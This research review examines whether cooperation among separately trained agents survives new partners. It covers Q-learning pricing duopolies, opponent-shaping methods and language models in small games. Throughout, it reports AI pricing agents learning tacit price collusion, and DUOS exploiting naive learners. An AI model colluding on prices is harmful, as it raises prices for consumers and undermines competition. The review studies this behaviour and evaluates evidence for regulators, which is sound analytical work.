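An agent that always charged the price with the highest entry might never discover a better one, so it sometimes picks a price at random. The probability of a random choice in period t is e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004 in the main experiment. That is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. The researchers treated a pair as trained once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 consecutive periods. They ran 1,000 training sessions.

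This schedule allows overfitting. Early on, the agents visit all parts of the table, but their rival is acting largely at random. Later, when the rival's behavior has settled, the pair visits only a few situations and updates only those entries. The rest of the table then holds little information about how to deal with a competent rival.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain,

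(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. This is one version of the collusion index. Because it subtracts the competitive profit first, it avoids a problem with proportional losses described earlier. In raw profits, even a complete collapse from the monopoly price to the competitive one would be a loss of only 34%.

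Trained pairs had an average profit gain of 85%, although the agents could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. The pairs settled into different pricing patterns. In 28% of sessions, both firms charged the same constant price. In 37%, they charged two different constant prices, and in the rest they repeated a cycle of prices.

### A rematch while the agents keep learning

Firms would probably train their pricing agents in simulation before using them in a market. This works well for games like Go because players with directly opposed interests can reuse almost everything they learned. Calvano and colleagues expected pricing to be different, since each pair of agents may learn to coordinate in its own way. They paired trained agents with new rivals and stopped all random choices, but let the agents continue to learn.

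The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Even this may overstate how much collusion survived, because the grid of prices doesn't include the exact equilibrium price, and two firms that both charged the nearest price above it would have a profit gain of about 12%. The researchers concluded that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific". Profits then recovered quite quickly as the agents adapted to their new rivals, though not to their original level.

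This experiment shows how a market might develop after one firm changes its software, but it imperfectly measures what an agent learned in training. The agents began to change their policies as soon as they started playing each other, so the 20% may already reflect some adaptation.

### Rematches between frozen policies

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, removed this ambiguity by switching learning off. They used the same kind of demand and the same learning algorithm, with 20 prices instead of 15. They repeated the experiment at eight cost levels, from 1 to 1.7 per unit, and raised product quality along with cost to keep the competitive and monopoly profits the same.

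In the simplest test, the researchers took one agent from each of two training runs that differed only in random seed and paired them in a market identical to the one they had trained in. The average collusion index had ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 between training partners, depending on the cost level, but it fell to about zero, the level of competitive play, between agents from different runs. The researchers first measured the index over 1,000 periods, then let the frozen policies continue until they settled into a stable pattern, but collusion did not return.

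Firms may also be wrong about a rival's costs. In a second test, each agent kept the cost it had trained with but met a rival with a different cost. Eschenbaum and colleagues arranged the results in a matrix of cost levels, with training partners on the diagonal, and used Lanctot and colleagues' formula to calculate an average loss of 72%.

This loss is smaller than the nearly complete loss between agents with identical costs, even though the market had changed in two ways instead of one. It is smaller because, when costs differed, the firm with lower costs often earned much more than the competitive profit, which raised the average. The remaining 28% therefore does not reliably measure how much cooperation survived.

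In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the frozen test on a larger scale with the original 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each, then formed 2,000 random pairs of agents from different runs. A frozen pair's long-run behaviour can depend on the prices it starts from, so they averaged each pair's results over all 225 combinations of starting prices. The collusion index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. In 7.4% of the new pairs, the firms charged less than the competitive price.

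Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) also found in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that two separately trained Q-learning agents can, if neither adapts, earn less than they would under competitive pricing.

| Study | Prices | Learning during the rematch | Index based on | Training partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 15 | On | Profit | 0.85 | About 0.20 at first |
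| Eschenbaum and colleagues | 20 | Off | Profit | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 15 | Off | Price | 0.669 | 0.134 |

The last study calculates the index from prices instead of profits, which makes collusion between training partners look lower than in the other studies. Near the monopoly price, profit changes little when the price does, so the two measures differ. An index of 0.669 corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If both firms charged that, their profit gain would be about 0.87, close to the 0.85 in the original study. By the same conversion, an index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.22. The conversion is rough for strangers, whose prices vary widely, but it suggests that collusion collapsed by almost the same amount in the two studies with 15 prices.

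### Rivals that were ready to cooperate

When two trained agents fail to cooperate, either one's policy could be the cause, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each of their 2,048 agents against nine simple scripted rivals. The agents' collusion index averaged 0.155 against these rivals, compared with 0.67 with their training partners. The average ranged from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

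Some of these low prices are sensible. A firm whose rival always charges the monopoly price earns most by undercutting it, because the rival never responds. A more telling script, grim trigger, charges a cooperative price until the other firm undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. An agent that could recognise this strategy would keep its own price high, but 77% of the agents undercut the script within four periods and never cooperated with it again.

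The test isn't entirely fair to the agents, because its starting price may differ from the one an agent had settled on in training, which would put the agent off its usual path from the first period. But this is also the overfitting view's point, that the agents had learned to keep prices high only along a particular path and couldn't do so when a willing partner offered another one.

### Overfitting, conventions and punishment

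Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that collusion collapsed just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. This counts against the explanation that part of the collapse comes from mismatched arbitrary conventions. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, some pairs settled on equal prices, others on unequal prices and others on cycles. Two agents from runs with different patterns might clash as two turn-takers do when they start on opposite actions.

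Their result doesn't rule out less visible conventions. In a repeated game, many different responses to a price cut can support the same high price. A firm might punish for one period or for five, and its rival has to know when to raise its own price again. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two training runs that had reached the same price and found that the agents responded differently to a price cut. They describe this as overfitting to the rival's strategy, but the agents could also have learned punishment schemes that are each complete and sensible but incompatible with each other.

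Calvano and colleagues believe that the agents have such schemes. When they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, the other firm cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. In about half of their sessions, neither agent could have gained by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same, at least in the situations the pair actually reached.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to a price cut and confirmed that a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents are returning to a familiar routine rather than punishing a cheat. As they acknowledge, a punishment rule could in principle respond to any change, so this result alone doesn't rule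 out punishment.

They then calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen agent. On average, a firm that switched to it would have earned 17.5% more than the training partner did. It would have gained little if the agents had learned effective punishments. The agents were poorly adapted even to their own training partners, except along the path the two usually followed. The two agents kept prices high because neither had tried the profitable deviations.

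In five further pairs, trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4%. Longer training may therefore reduce the problem, though five pairs are too few to estimate by how much.

Overfitting can also help explain why the pricing duopoly and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gave different results. Both are social dilemmas, but LOLA agents from different runs cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Those agents had to learn responses to only four combinations of previous actions, while the pricing agents had 225. Agents leave more situations unpractised in larger games, which also fits the finding that losses grew with map size in laser tag. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the learning algorithms differ and the duopoly offers many more ways to cooperate.

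Eschenbaum and colleagues provide more direct evidence that excess detail causes the failure. When they let each agent see only its own last price, so that it could not tailor its policy to its rival's moves, the level of collusion reached in training stayed almost the same in the rematch. Firms might therefore collude by agreeing on how to design their software, even if they train it separately. The researchers advise competition authorities to watch for such agreements.

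### Tables and neural networks

All three rematching studies used nearly the same market and the same learning algorithm. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to tabular Q-learning with one form of demand, one grid of 15 prices and one discount factor. Eschenbaum and colleagues varied the firms' costs and used a different grid, but kept the rest of the set-up. The evidence for a collapse is therefore very strong in this setting but thin for other pricing software.

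The Q-table may exaggerate the problem. Q-learning updates one entry at a time and treats prices of 1.70 and 1.74 as unrelated, so an agent can have plenty of practice in one situation and none in a nearly identical one. A neural network usually gives similar answers in similar situations, so it might respond more sensibly to a rival whose prices are slightly unfamiliar. However, Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag agents used neural networks and still lost up to 72% of their score.

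Most studies of pricing with deep reinforcement learning have not tested whether policies overfit to their training partner. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares several algorithms but pits each one only against itself. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) introduces a deep Q-learning agent into a market with an existing pricing agent. The new agent is designed to adapt to its rival, so the study doesn't measure how well a frozen policy performs against a rival it didn't train with.

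In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained 100 pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market with soft actor-critic, a deep-learning method that can choose any price in a range rather than only prices on a grid. Training took 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. Frick then froze the policies and forced one agent to undercut the other, but tested only agents that had trained together.

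The average profit gain was about 30%, with individual pairs between 10% and 60%, so these agents had less collusive profit to lose than the Q-learning agents. In 36% of the tests, undercutting for one period was unprofitable. In the pair that Frick examined in most detail, each agent priced low when its rival priced low and high when its rival priced high. Such a simple rule could work with an unfamiliar agent that follows a similar one.

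Frick names rematching as a direction for future work, but the results would need careful interpretation because some of Frick's agents seem to charge high prices whatever their rival does. These agents would continue to do so against a rival they had not trained with, and the collusion index could stay above zero even though neither agent was responding to the other.

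## The view that cooperation usually transfers: seeds, algorithms and language models

Eschenbaum and colleagues' pricing agents kept almost all of their collusion with new partners when each agent could see only its own last price, so independently trained agents can still cooperate. LOLA agents from different runs also mostly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, and separately trained agents performed almost as well together in gathering and pathfinding tasks as they did with their training partners. On this view, cooperation usually survives a change of partner, and the failures come from particular games and training methods.

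On this view, cross-play failures come from particular features of the games and algorithms tested. Hanabi has many equally good codes, Bach or Stravinsky has rival ways to divide the gains, and the pricing agents stop updating most of their table long before training ends. Without such features, separate runs would rarely produce incompatible policies. Most cross-play tests also freeze the policies, which prevents further learning that might resolve a misunderstanding. If the view is right, agents that keep learning should cooperate with partners from any seed in a game with one obvious way to cooperate.

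### Learning rules from different seeds

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested something close to this. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own updates to steer what the partner learns, as LOLA does. LOLA's designers derived its update formula by hand. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce the updates, and they call the result DUOS. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it works as follows:

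1. Two agents start with random policies and play a match of 20 rounds.
2. After the match, the network reads the agent's own record of what both players did in each situation and what the agent earned.
3. The network changes the agent's probability of cooperating in each of five situations: the first round, and the four possible pairs of previous actions.
4. The agents play the next match with their new policies. After 50 matches, the policies return to random values.

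During testing, the network is frozen but continues to adjust a policy. Pairing different seeds therefore matches two separately trained learning rules, each building a policy from scratch while playing the other. This is an easier test than the rematches between frozen pricing agents.

The researchers trained five rules, each from a different seed. When a rule played against a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% in the final rounds. Pairs of rules from different seeds had similar learning curves. The average payoff across both kinds of pair was 2.93 per round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation.

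Lee and colleagues also tested the same rules, without retraining, on Chicken and the Stag Hunt. They don't report different-seed payoffs separately for these games, but they give averages for same-seed pairs and for all pairs. In Chicken, both averages are 2.92 out of 3. In the Stag Hunt, the average is 3.80 out of 4 for same-seed pairs and 3.79 for all pairs. Most of the possible pairings among five seeds are between different seeds, so a serious loss in those pairings would have lowered the all-pairs average.

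The design explains part of this success. DUOS computes each update twice, once with the two actions' names swapped, and combines the results, so the update can't depend on what an action is called. Other-Play removes arbitrary labels for the same reason. In self-play training, each agent was also credited with the pair's average payoff, which directly rewarded cooperation between copies.

The games also make transfer easier. In Chicken, the players get the highest total payoff when both swerve, and they split it equally, with 3 each. No game in the study resembles the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The results therefore support transfer in symmetric games but do not test the argument about normative disagreement.

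The Coin Game provides little evidence about whether cooperation transfers. A version of DUOS built for that game earned only 0.014 per step with other DUOS agents, so there was hardly any cooperation that could fail to transfer. Its rule had become an ordinary learning method that did no shaping.

### Tournaments between algorithms

Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments between DUOS and other learning methods. LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's policy from the partner's actions. M-FOS learns to choose its next policy based on both players' current policies, and SHAPER responds to everything it has observed since the first match. A naive learner does no shaping. The table gives each player's average payoff per round over 50 matches, including the early matches, when the agents are still learning.

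| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS and DUOS, all seeds | 2.93, 2.93 | 2.92, 2.92 | 3.79, 3.79 |
| DUOS and LOLA-OM | 2.58, 2.76 | 2.44, 2.54 | 3.56, 3.47 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73, 2.00 | 0.11, 0.30 | 3.71, 3.57 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42, 1.35 | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |
| DUOS and a naive learner | 3.96, 0.90 | 3.51, 1.74 | 3.36, 2.49 |
| *Full cooperation* | *3, 3* | *3, 3* | *4, 4* |

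DUOS and LOLA-OM come close to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although one rule came from training and the other was derived by hand. Whether M-FOS and SHAPER cooperate with each other depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, where a player can always earn 3 by hunting hare, they get 3.97 each, or 97% of what cooperation can add. In Chicken, they both drive straight and crash in more than nine rounds out of ten.

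M-FOS and SHAPER also do badly with copies of themselves in Chicken, so that crash isn't strictly a cross-play failure. They have the two lowest self-play scores in that game and the two highest in the Stag Hunt. Lee and colleagues suggest that both learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. For these methods, self-play scores predict cross-play scores fairly well.

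M-FOS can learn to cooperate if it trains with another M-FOS learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such pairs averaged 2.988 out of 3. But the researchers scored only learners that had trained together, so the result doesn't show whether they would cooperate with new partners.

Reciprocator, a method that rewards an agent for returning its partner's favours and injuries, is a better candidate for genuine cross-play failure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it had the second-best self-play score among the tournament entrants. When paired with DUOS, it earned 1.82 per round and DUOS earned 2.53. Their total was 4.35, compared with 5.86 for two DUOS agents, and most of the shortfall was in Reciprocator's score.

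DUOS exploits naive learners even more. By the end of the 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When the matches were replayed with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had drawn it into cooperating by changing its policy over the course of the matches. An agent can therefore cooperate almost perfectly with every other seed of its own method and still exploit a partner that learns differently.

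The tournament did not include two other recent shaping methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment. Lee and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method's published result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They reproduced LOQA's result in one of three seeds with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. They reproduced Advantage Alignment's result in none of six seeds, though they had to rebuild the experiment because the method's designers had released no code for it. These attempts did not test how the trained agents play with independently trained partners, but they show that a new training run may not produce any cooperation to transfer.

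### Language models in four small games

Language models from different companies are a clear case of independently trained agents. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested two Llama models (8B and 70B parameters) and two Qwen models (32B and 72B). They ran every ordered pairing of different models ten times in each of four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation failed only in pairs that included the 8B model, which also defects against its own copies. Models that cooperate with their own copies cooperated no less with each other.

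This perfect transfer depends on asking the models for a one-word answer. When told to reason step by step first, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating with its copies to almost always defecting. The two larger Qwen models also moved most of the way towards defection on average, though their results varied widely between runs. In mixed pairs, reasoning weakened both the cooperation among large models and the collapse caused by the small one.

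In the study's version of Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (2, 1) if both players choose Opera and (1, 2) if both choose Football. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on Opera when they answered without reasoning, even though the second player would have scored higher if both had chosen Football. Independently trained models thus solved the kind of problem that LOLA agents fail to solve, and they did so the first time they played each other.

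How the models solved it is less clear. Opera is the first player's favourite, but the prompt also lists it first, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos can't separate the two effects. Models that tend to pick the first option listed would coordinate just as well without any rule about who should give way. When the models reasoned before answering, the second player started to choose Football, its own favourite, and coordination became less reliable.

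In self-play, this success can depend on randomness in the model's answers. When Qwen2.5-32B always chose its most probable answer, it alternated between Opera and Football exactly out of step with its copy. The pair mismatched in all 50 rounds and earned nothing, like the turn-takers that start on opposite actions. With some randomness in its answers, the same model coordinated most of the time.

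In the Stag Hunt, every pairing reached an equilibrium or came very close. Cooperation is impossible in the remaining game, Matching Pennies, because one player wins a point when the two choices match and the other wins it when they differ. Pairs of larger models alternated between heads and tails in step, while pairs with the 8B model broke the alternation. The alternating pairs used heads and tails equally often, as the equilibrium requires, but the player in the first seat could still finish up to 64 points ahead. The study's main measure compares only how often each action occurs, so a pair can look balanced even when one player steadily beats the other.

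### Coordination with fully shared payoffs

Hayler and colleagues found that even copies of the same model often failed to cooperate in games where both players receive the same payoff, which should be easier because neither can gain by defecting. In the cat-and-dog game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored zero or less in 53% of games, and two copies of GPT-5.2 did so in 9%. Removing the wall would have guaranteed either pair 5 points.

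Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. It acted as though it shared a signal with its copy, but it didn't use that signal consistently. Pairing different models therefore explains only part of their poor results in this game.

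Repetition made a large difference. Hayler and colleagues ran a ten-round version that replaced the animals with coloured levers and the light with shapes. Always taking the safe option earns 50 points in total, and perfect signalling earns 100. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents 83. Players who see each round's result can settle on a signal as they go, which supports the idea that one-shot tests make coordination look more fragile than it would be in a longer relationship, because they give players no chance to adapt.

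The models also did well in a game that resembles two cars meeting at a narrow point in a road. One has to go first while the other waits, and the rules don't assign the roles. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed by the researchers' standard, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games. In Hint-Guess, where one player (the hinter) shows a card to help the other identify a target card, models matched the scores of human players and used the same strategies. For example, if no card in the hinter's hand resembles the target, the hinter can still point to it by showing a card that resembles none of the wrong answers.

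Most of these scores come from a model playing with itself. For models that choose their own moves, the researchers paired different models in only a few games, chiefly cat-and-dog, because of the cost. Models that write their strategies as computer code were tested more widely, and these showed a clear gap between self-play and cross-play in most games. The evidence on coordination between different models is therefore thinner than the Prisoner's Dilemma results and less favourable to the view.

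### Pricing agents that differ from one another

Keppo and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), asked which differences between pricing agents break up collusion. They had open-source language models set prices in a repeated market. When the agents were alike, prices rose 22% above the competitive level. The researchers then varied one thing at a time.

| Difference between the agents | Effect on collusion |
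|---|---|
| One is more patient than the other | Price increase falls from 22% to 10% |
| One has better access to data | Price increase falls from 22% to 7% |
| A language model competes with a Q-learning agent | Collusion breaks up |
| More language models compete | Collusion breaks up |
| One model has 32 billion parameters, the other 14 billion | Collusion survives |

The last row is good evidence for transfer, because two models of different sizes come from different training runs and still kept prices high. Keppo and colleagues report that the pair did this differently from identical agents, with one model leading and the other following. A difference in size can therefore change how models cooperate without preventing cooperation.

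Differences in patience or data access between agents reduce collusion by changing the incentives or information it depends on, which has little to do with separate training. In Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, the later losses from undercutting the monopoly price outweigh the immediate gain only if a firm's discount factor is above about 0.39. A firm with a discount factor of 0.3 would therefore undercut its rival even if the two had trained together for years, and a patient rival couldn't deter it by threatening those losses. Poor data has a similar effect, because a firm can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice.

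Pairing language models with Q-learning agents comes closer to a true cross-algorithm failure. Language models collude with each other, and so do Q-learning agents that train together, but a language model and a Q-learning agent don't. Their strategies could be incompatible, or the cause could be speed, since a Q-learning agent learns slowly while a language model can respond sensibly from the start.

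These failures are good news for regulators. The blog post *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites the study as evidence that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. That inference is sound for differences in algorithm, patience and data. It is weaker for a market in which every firm buys a language model of a different size, because model size was the one difference under which collusion persisted.

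### Shared training data

A sceptic could accept all the successes among language models and still deny that they show robust cooperation. Different companies train their models on much the same text, so two models might cooperate because they learned the same habits from it. Agents that share a habit will look compatible until they meet a situation or a partner that the habit doesn't fit.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide the best evidence for this objection. They kept the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma but renamed the actions Circle and Square, dropped the name of the game and rescaled the payoffs. The three larger models' average cooperation rates with copies of themselves fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. The new action names caused most of the drop. When the researchers made the other changes but kept the words Cooperate and Defect, the models still cooperated in about 90%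 of rounds or more.

In six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. The researchers also examined the internals of the 8B model and found a strong bias towards cooperation in an early version not yet trained to follow instructions. They suggest that the bias comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they didn't measure this.

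In Hayler and colleagues' coordination games, a shared habit hurt language models when it conflicted with the payoffs. In a small card game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player can use an action to signal their card to the second. In the version mentioned earlier, the language models nearly always agreed on the alphabetical code, although the reverse code works equally well. In the original version, only the reverse code earns the top score. A traditional learning agent would have no trouble with the original version, since it has a single best answer. The language models did worse on it than on the version with two equally good codes, because some followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet.

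The same thing happened in another game, where players had to choose the same lever. One lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, and another had a big red arrow next to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Both choices are sensible, and both draw on ideas that any large collection of human text would contain. Models trained on shared data can therefore still learn conflicting conventions.

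Pricing raises the same issue in a purer form. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a duopoly in which both sellers rely on the same pre-trained model, described partly by its internal bias. Both sellers get the same bias, so high prices could result even if neither agent has learned to cooperate with a rival.

Shared data can't be the whole explanation, however. The two Llama models come from the same company and generation, but they behave in opposite ways in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The early version of the 8B model leaned strongly towards cooperation, so its later training must have weakened that tendency. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also used different signals for a dog, despite having similar data.

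Some language models can also coordinate without shared labels for their options. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, two players choose among five levers for ten rounds and earn a point each time they pick the same one. Each player sees the levers in its own random order, so a habit such as always choosing the first lever doesn't help. Random choices would earn 2 points on average. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents earned 6.1 and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents earned 7.2, so they must have used what happened in earlier rounds. The players in each pair were copies of the same model, so they may still have shared a way of searching for a match.

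The objection also matters less for predicting whether next year's language models will cooperate with one another in a familiar setting. That prediction can rely on a shared habit, wherever it came from, as long as the models keep sharing it. The habit is not a reliable guide to whether they will cooperate in a market with unfamiliar terms, or with an agent that never read any human text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran their relabelled games only between copies of the same model. Pairing different models in those games would show whether they still cooperate without the familiar words.

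## Tests that separate the three explanations of failure

A low cross-play score shows that two agents failed to cooperate, but not why. They may have attached different labels to the same plan, they may follow different principles for sharing the gains, or they may lack practice in the situations an unfamiliar partner creates. Researchers can tell these causes apart by removing one and checking whether the agents then cooperate.

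| Change | If labels are to blame | If disagreement is to blame | If overfitting is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the options at random during training | Cooperation returns | Failure remains | Failure mostly remains |
| Pair agents whose runs reached the same outcome | Cooperation returns if their labels also match | Cooperation returns | Failure remains |
| Give agents practice in unusual situations | Failure remains | Failure remains | Cooperation returns |

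Other-Play passed the relabelling test in Hanabi, but the test works only in games with symmetries. Prices have none, because swapping the names of 1.70 and 1.74 changes what customers pay. Arbitrary conventions can still arise in a pricing game, but random relabelling can't reveal them.

Stastny and colleagues provide the best test of the disagreement explanation. In their comparison, agents mostly cooperated when they had the same welfare function, but usually not when their functions differed. Disagreement over principles can't explain the mild losses that remained between agents with the same function.

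The pricing duopoly leaves less room for such a dispute. If two identical firms both charge the monopoly price, they maximize their total profit, the smaller of their two profits and the product of the two, so the three main welfare functions are all maximized by the same outcome. But many training runs ended with unequal prices, so two agents from different runs could still expect different divisions of the profit. Pairing agents whose runs ended at the same price removes this possibility.

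### Rematches between agents that had reached the same price

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this test on frozen Q-learning agents. Rematched pairs whose original runs had settled on the same price had an average collusion index of 0.138, compared with 0.134 for all rematched pairs and 0.669 for training partners. Matching the price recovered less than 1% of the lost collusion, so disagreement over the price level explains almost none of the loss.

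In each period, a frozen agent looks up the last two prices in its table and charges the price it finds there. Suppose that in two runs, both firms settled on a constant price of 1.78. An agent from either run responds to (1.78, 1.78) by charging 1.78. If the researchers paired an agent from one run with an agent from the other and started them at that price, both would keep charging it forever.

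But the researchers averaged each pair's results over all 225 combinations of starting prices, and the shared price is only one of them. By itself, it would raise the average by about 0.002. The low score therefore means that hardly any other starting prices lead the two agents to the price they both know, even though they could keep colluding once there.

### Recovering from one mistake

The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier is a smaller game that shows how this can happen. A player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last action. Win-stay-lose-shift also starts by cooperating, but repeats its own last action after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0.

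Any two of these strategies cooperate forever if nobody makes a mistake. The table shows what happens after every possible round. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first player's action is written first.

| Last round | Next round: two tit-for-tat players | Next round: two win-stay-lose-shift players | Next round: tit-for-tat first, win-stay-lose-shift second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CC | CC |
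| CD | DC | DD | DD |
| DC | CD | DD | CD |
| DD | DD | CC | DC |

Suppose the first player defects once by mistake, so the round is DC. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, which earns each of them 3 per round. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. The mixed pair goes from DC to CD to DD and back to DC. Over these three rounds, each player earns 5, 0 and 1 in some order, for an average of 2, which is less than either strategy earns with its own copy.

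A state is everything the players' next actions depend on, which here is the last pair of actions. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that the players keep repeating once they reach it. Its basin is the set of states that lead to it, including its own. Two win-stay-lose-shift players have one attractor, CC, and its basin contains all four states. The mixed pair has two attractors, CC and the three-round cycle. The basin of CC contains only CC, and the cycle consists of the other three states.

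Both strategies in this example are simple, complete rules that aim for the same outcome, and neither has an untrained state. They fail together because they repair cooperation differently. So when two agents that aim for the same outcome fail to cooperate, the cause isn't a dispute over the outcome, but neither agent necessarily learned badly. Each may have learned sound responses that don't work with the other's.

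### Maps of the pricing agents' states

Eschenbaum and colleagues drew the same kind of map for pricing agents. Each agent chose from 20 prices, which made 400 possible pairs of previous prices. For each pair, they looked up both agents' next prices and drew an arrow to that new pair.

Two pairs of agents trained in identical markets with different seeds and reached the same high price. One pair eventually reached that price from every state, but the other ended up at different prices or in cycles from some states, so a disturbance could end its collusion for good.

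The researchers then matched one agent from each pair with an agent from another pair and drew new maps. The mixed pairs could end up in several patterns, but none was the high price that both agents had charged in training. By the lookup argument above, two agents that start at a shared constant price should stay there, so the important finding is that play starting from the other states doesn't lead to that price.

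These maps only illustrate the types, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso mapped all 1,024 of their trained pairs to find how common each type is. In 914 of them (89%), all 225 states led to the same attractor, so these pairs would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

Some of this stability comes from the set-up rather than from learning, because prices must eventually repeat when policies are frozen and the number of states is limited. To measure the effect of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also mapped pairs of agents with random tables.

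| Measure | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the old prices after a forced change | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return, in periods | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Training made the return faster and more reliable, but even random tables returned most of the time. The basin also depends on both agents' tables, so replacing one agent can change where almost every state leads. Likewise, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing one of two win-stay-lose-shift players with tit-for-tat shrinks the basin of mutual cooperation from four states to one.

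### How fading exploration leaves states untrained

Once random exploration fades, Q-learning agents rarely go beyond a few states near their usual path. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the table entries for other states keep their initial values or are based on only a few samples.

"Untrained" is slightly too strong for the settings in the original pricing study. Calvano and colleagues estimated that random exploration alone would update each entry about 20 times, leaving the initial value with about 3% of the weight. But most of those updates happened while the rival was also choosing many of its prices at random. Frick points out that an agent can't learn to collude with such a rival, because punishing it would not change its behaviour.

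If too little practice in each state weakens coordination, adding prices should weaken it further, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by using a finer price grid without lengthening the training. The collusion index between agents trained together fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

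This result fits the overfitting view, but it doesn't show how well the agents would do with partners they hadn't trained with. The fixed training time may also exaggerate the effect. Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until the agents' behaviour stabilised, and still found an average profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

### Did the agents learn to punish?

Whether rematched agents fail because of poor learning or incompatible punishments depends partly on whether they learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues believe that their agents did. After a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further in the next period. The researchers argue that this is what one would expect from a punishment, but not from a mechanical return to the old price.

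Agents also priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or maximized only immediate profit. Punishment can't work in either case, because an agent without memory can't respond to a price cut and one that ignores future profit isn't deterred by a later response. The high prices in the main experiment therefore seem to depend on conditions under which punishment can work.

The same group later defended this reading in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), arguing that agents exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices "spurious" when they appear in markets where collusion is impossible or can't be an equilibrium, and study how the amount and type of exploration determine whether genuine or spurious collusion emerges.

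Lopes de Moraes and De Losso disagree, partly because they interpret the state maps differently. Calvano and colleagues also found that in 92% of their sessions, every state led back to the usual prices. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after a disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that if every state leads back to the same prices, this will happen whether a firm has cut or raised its price, so the return can't show that the agents are punishing anyone. The further cut after a small deviation is also weaker evidence of punishment than it seems, because a lookup table can jump to any price, so prices need not return smoothly even when no punishment is involved.

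A better test is whether a firm could profit by departing from its usual strategy. This is a separate question from whether cooperation recovers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, two win-stay-lose-shift players recover from every mistake, but either could gain about 1.4% by defecting forever. The defector would earn 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which at a discount factor of 0.96 is worth about 76.0 in total, compared with 75 for constant cooperation.

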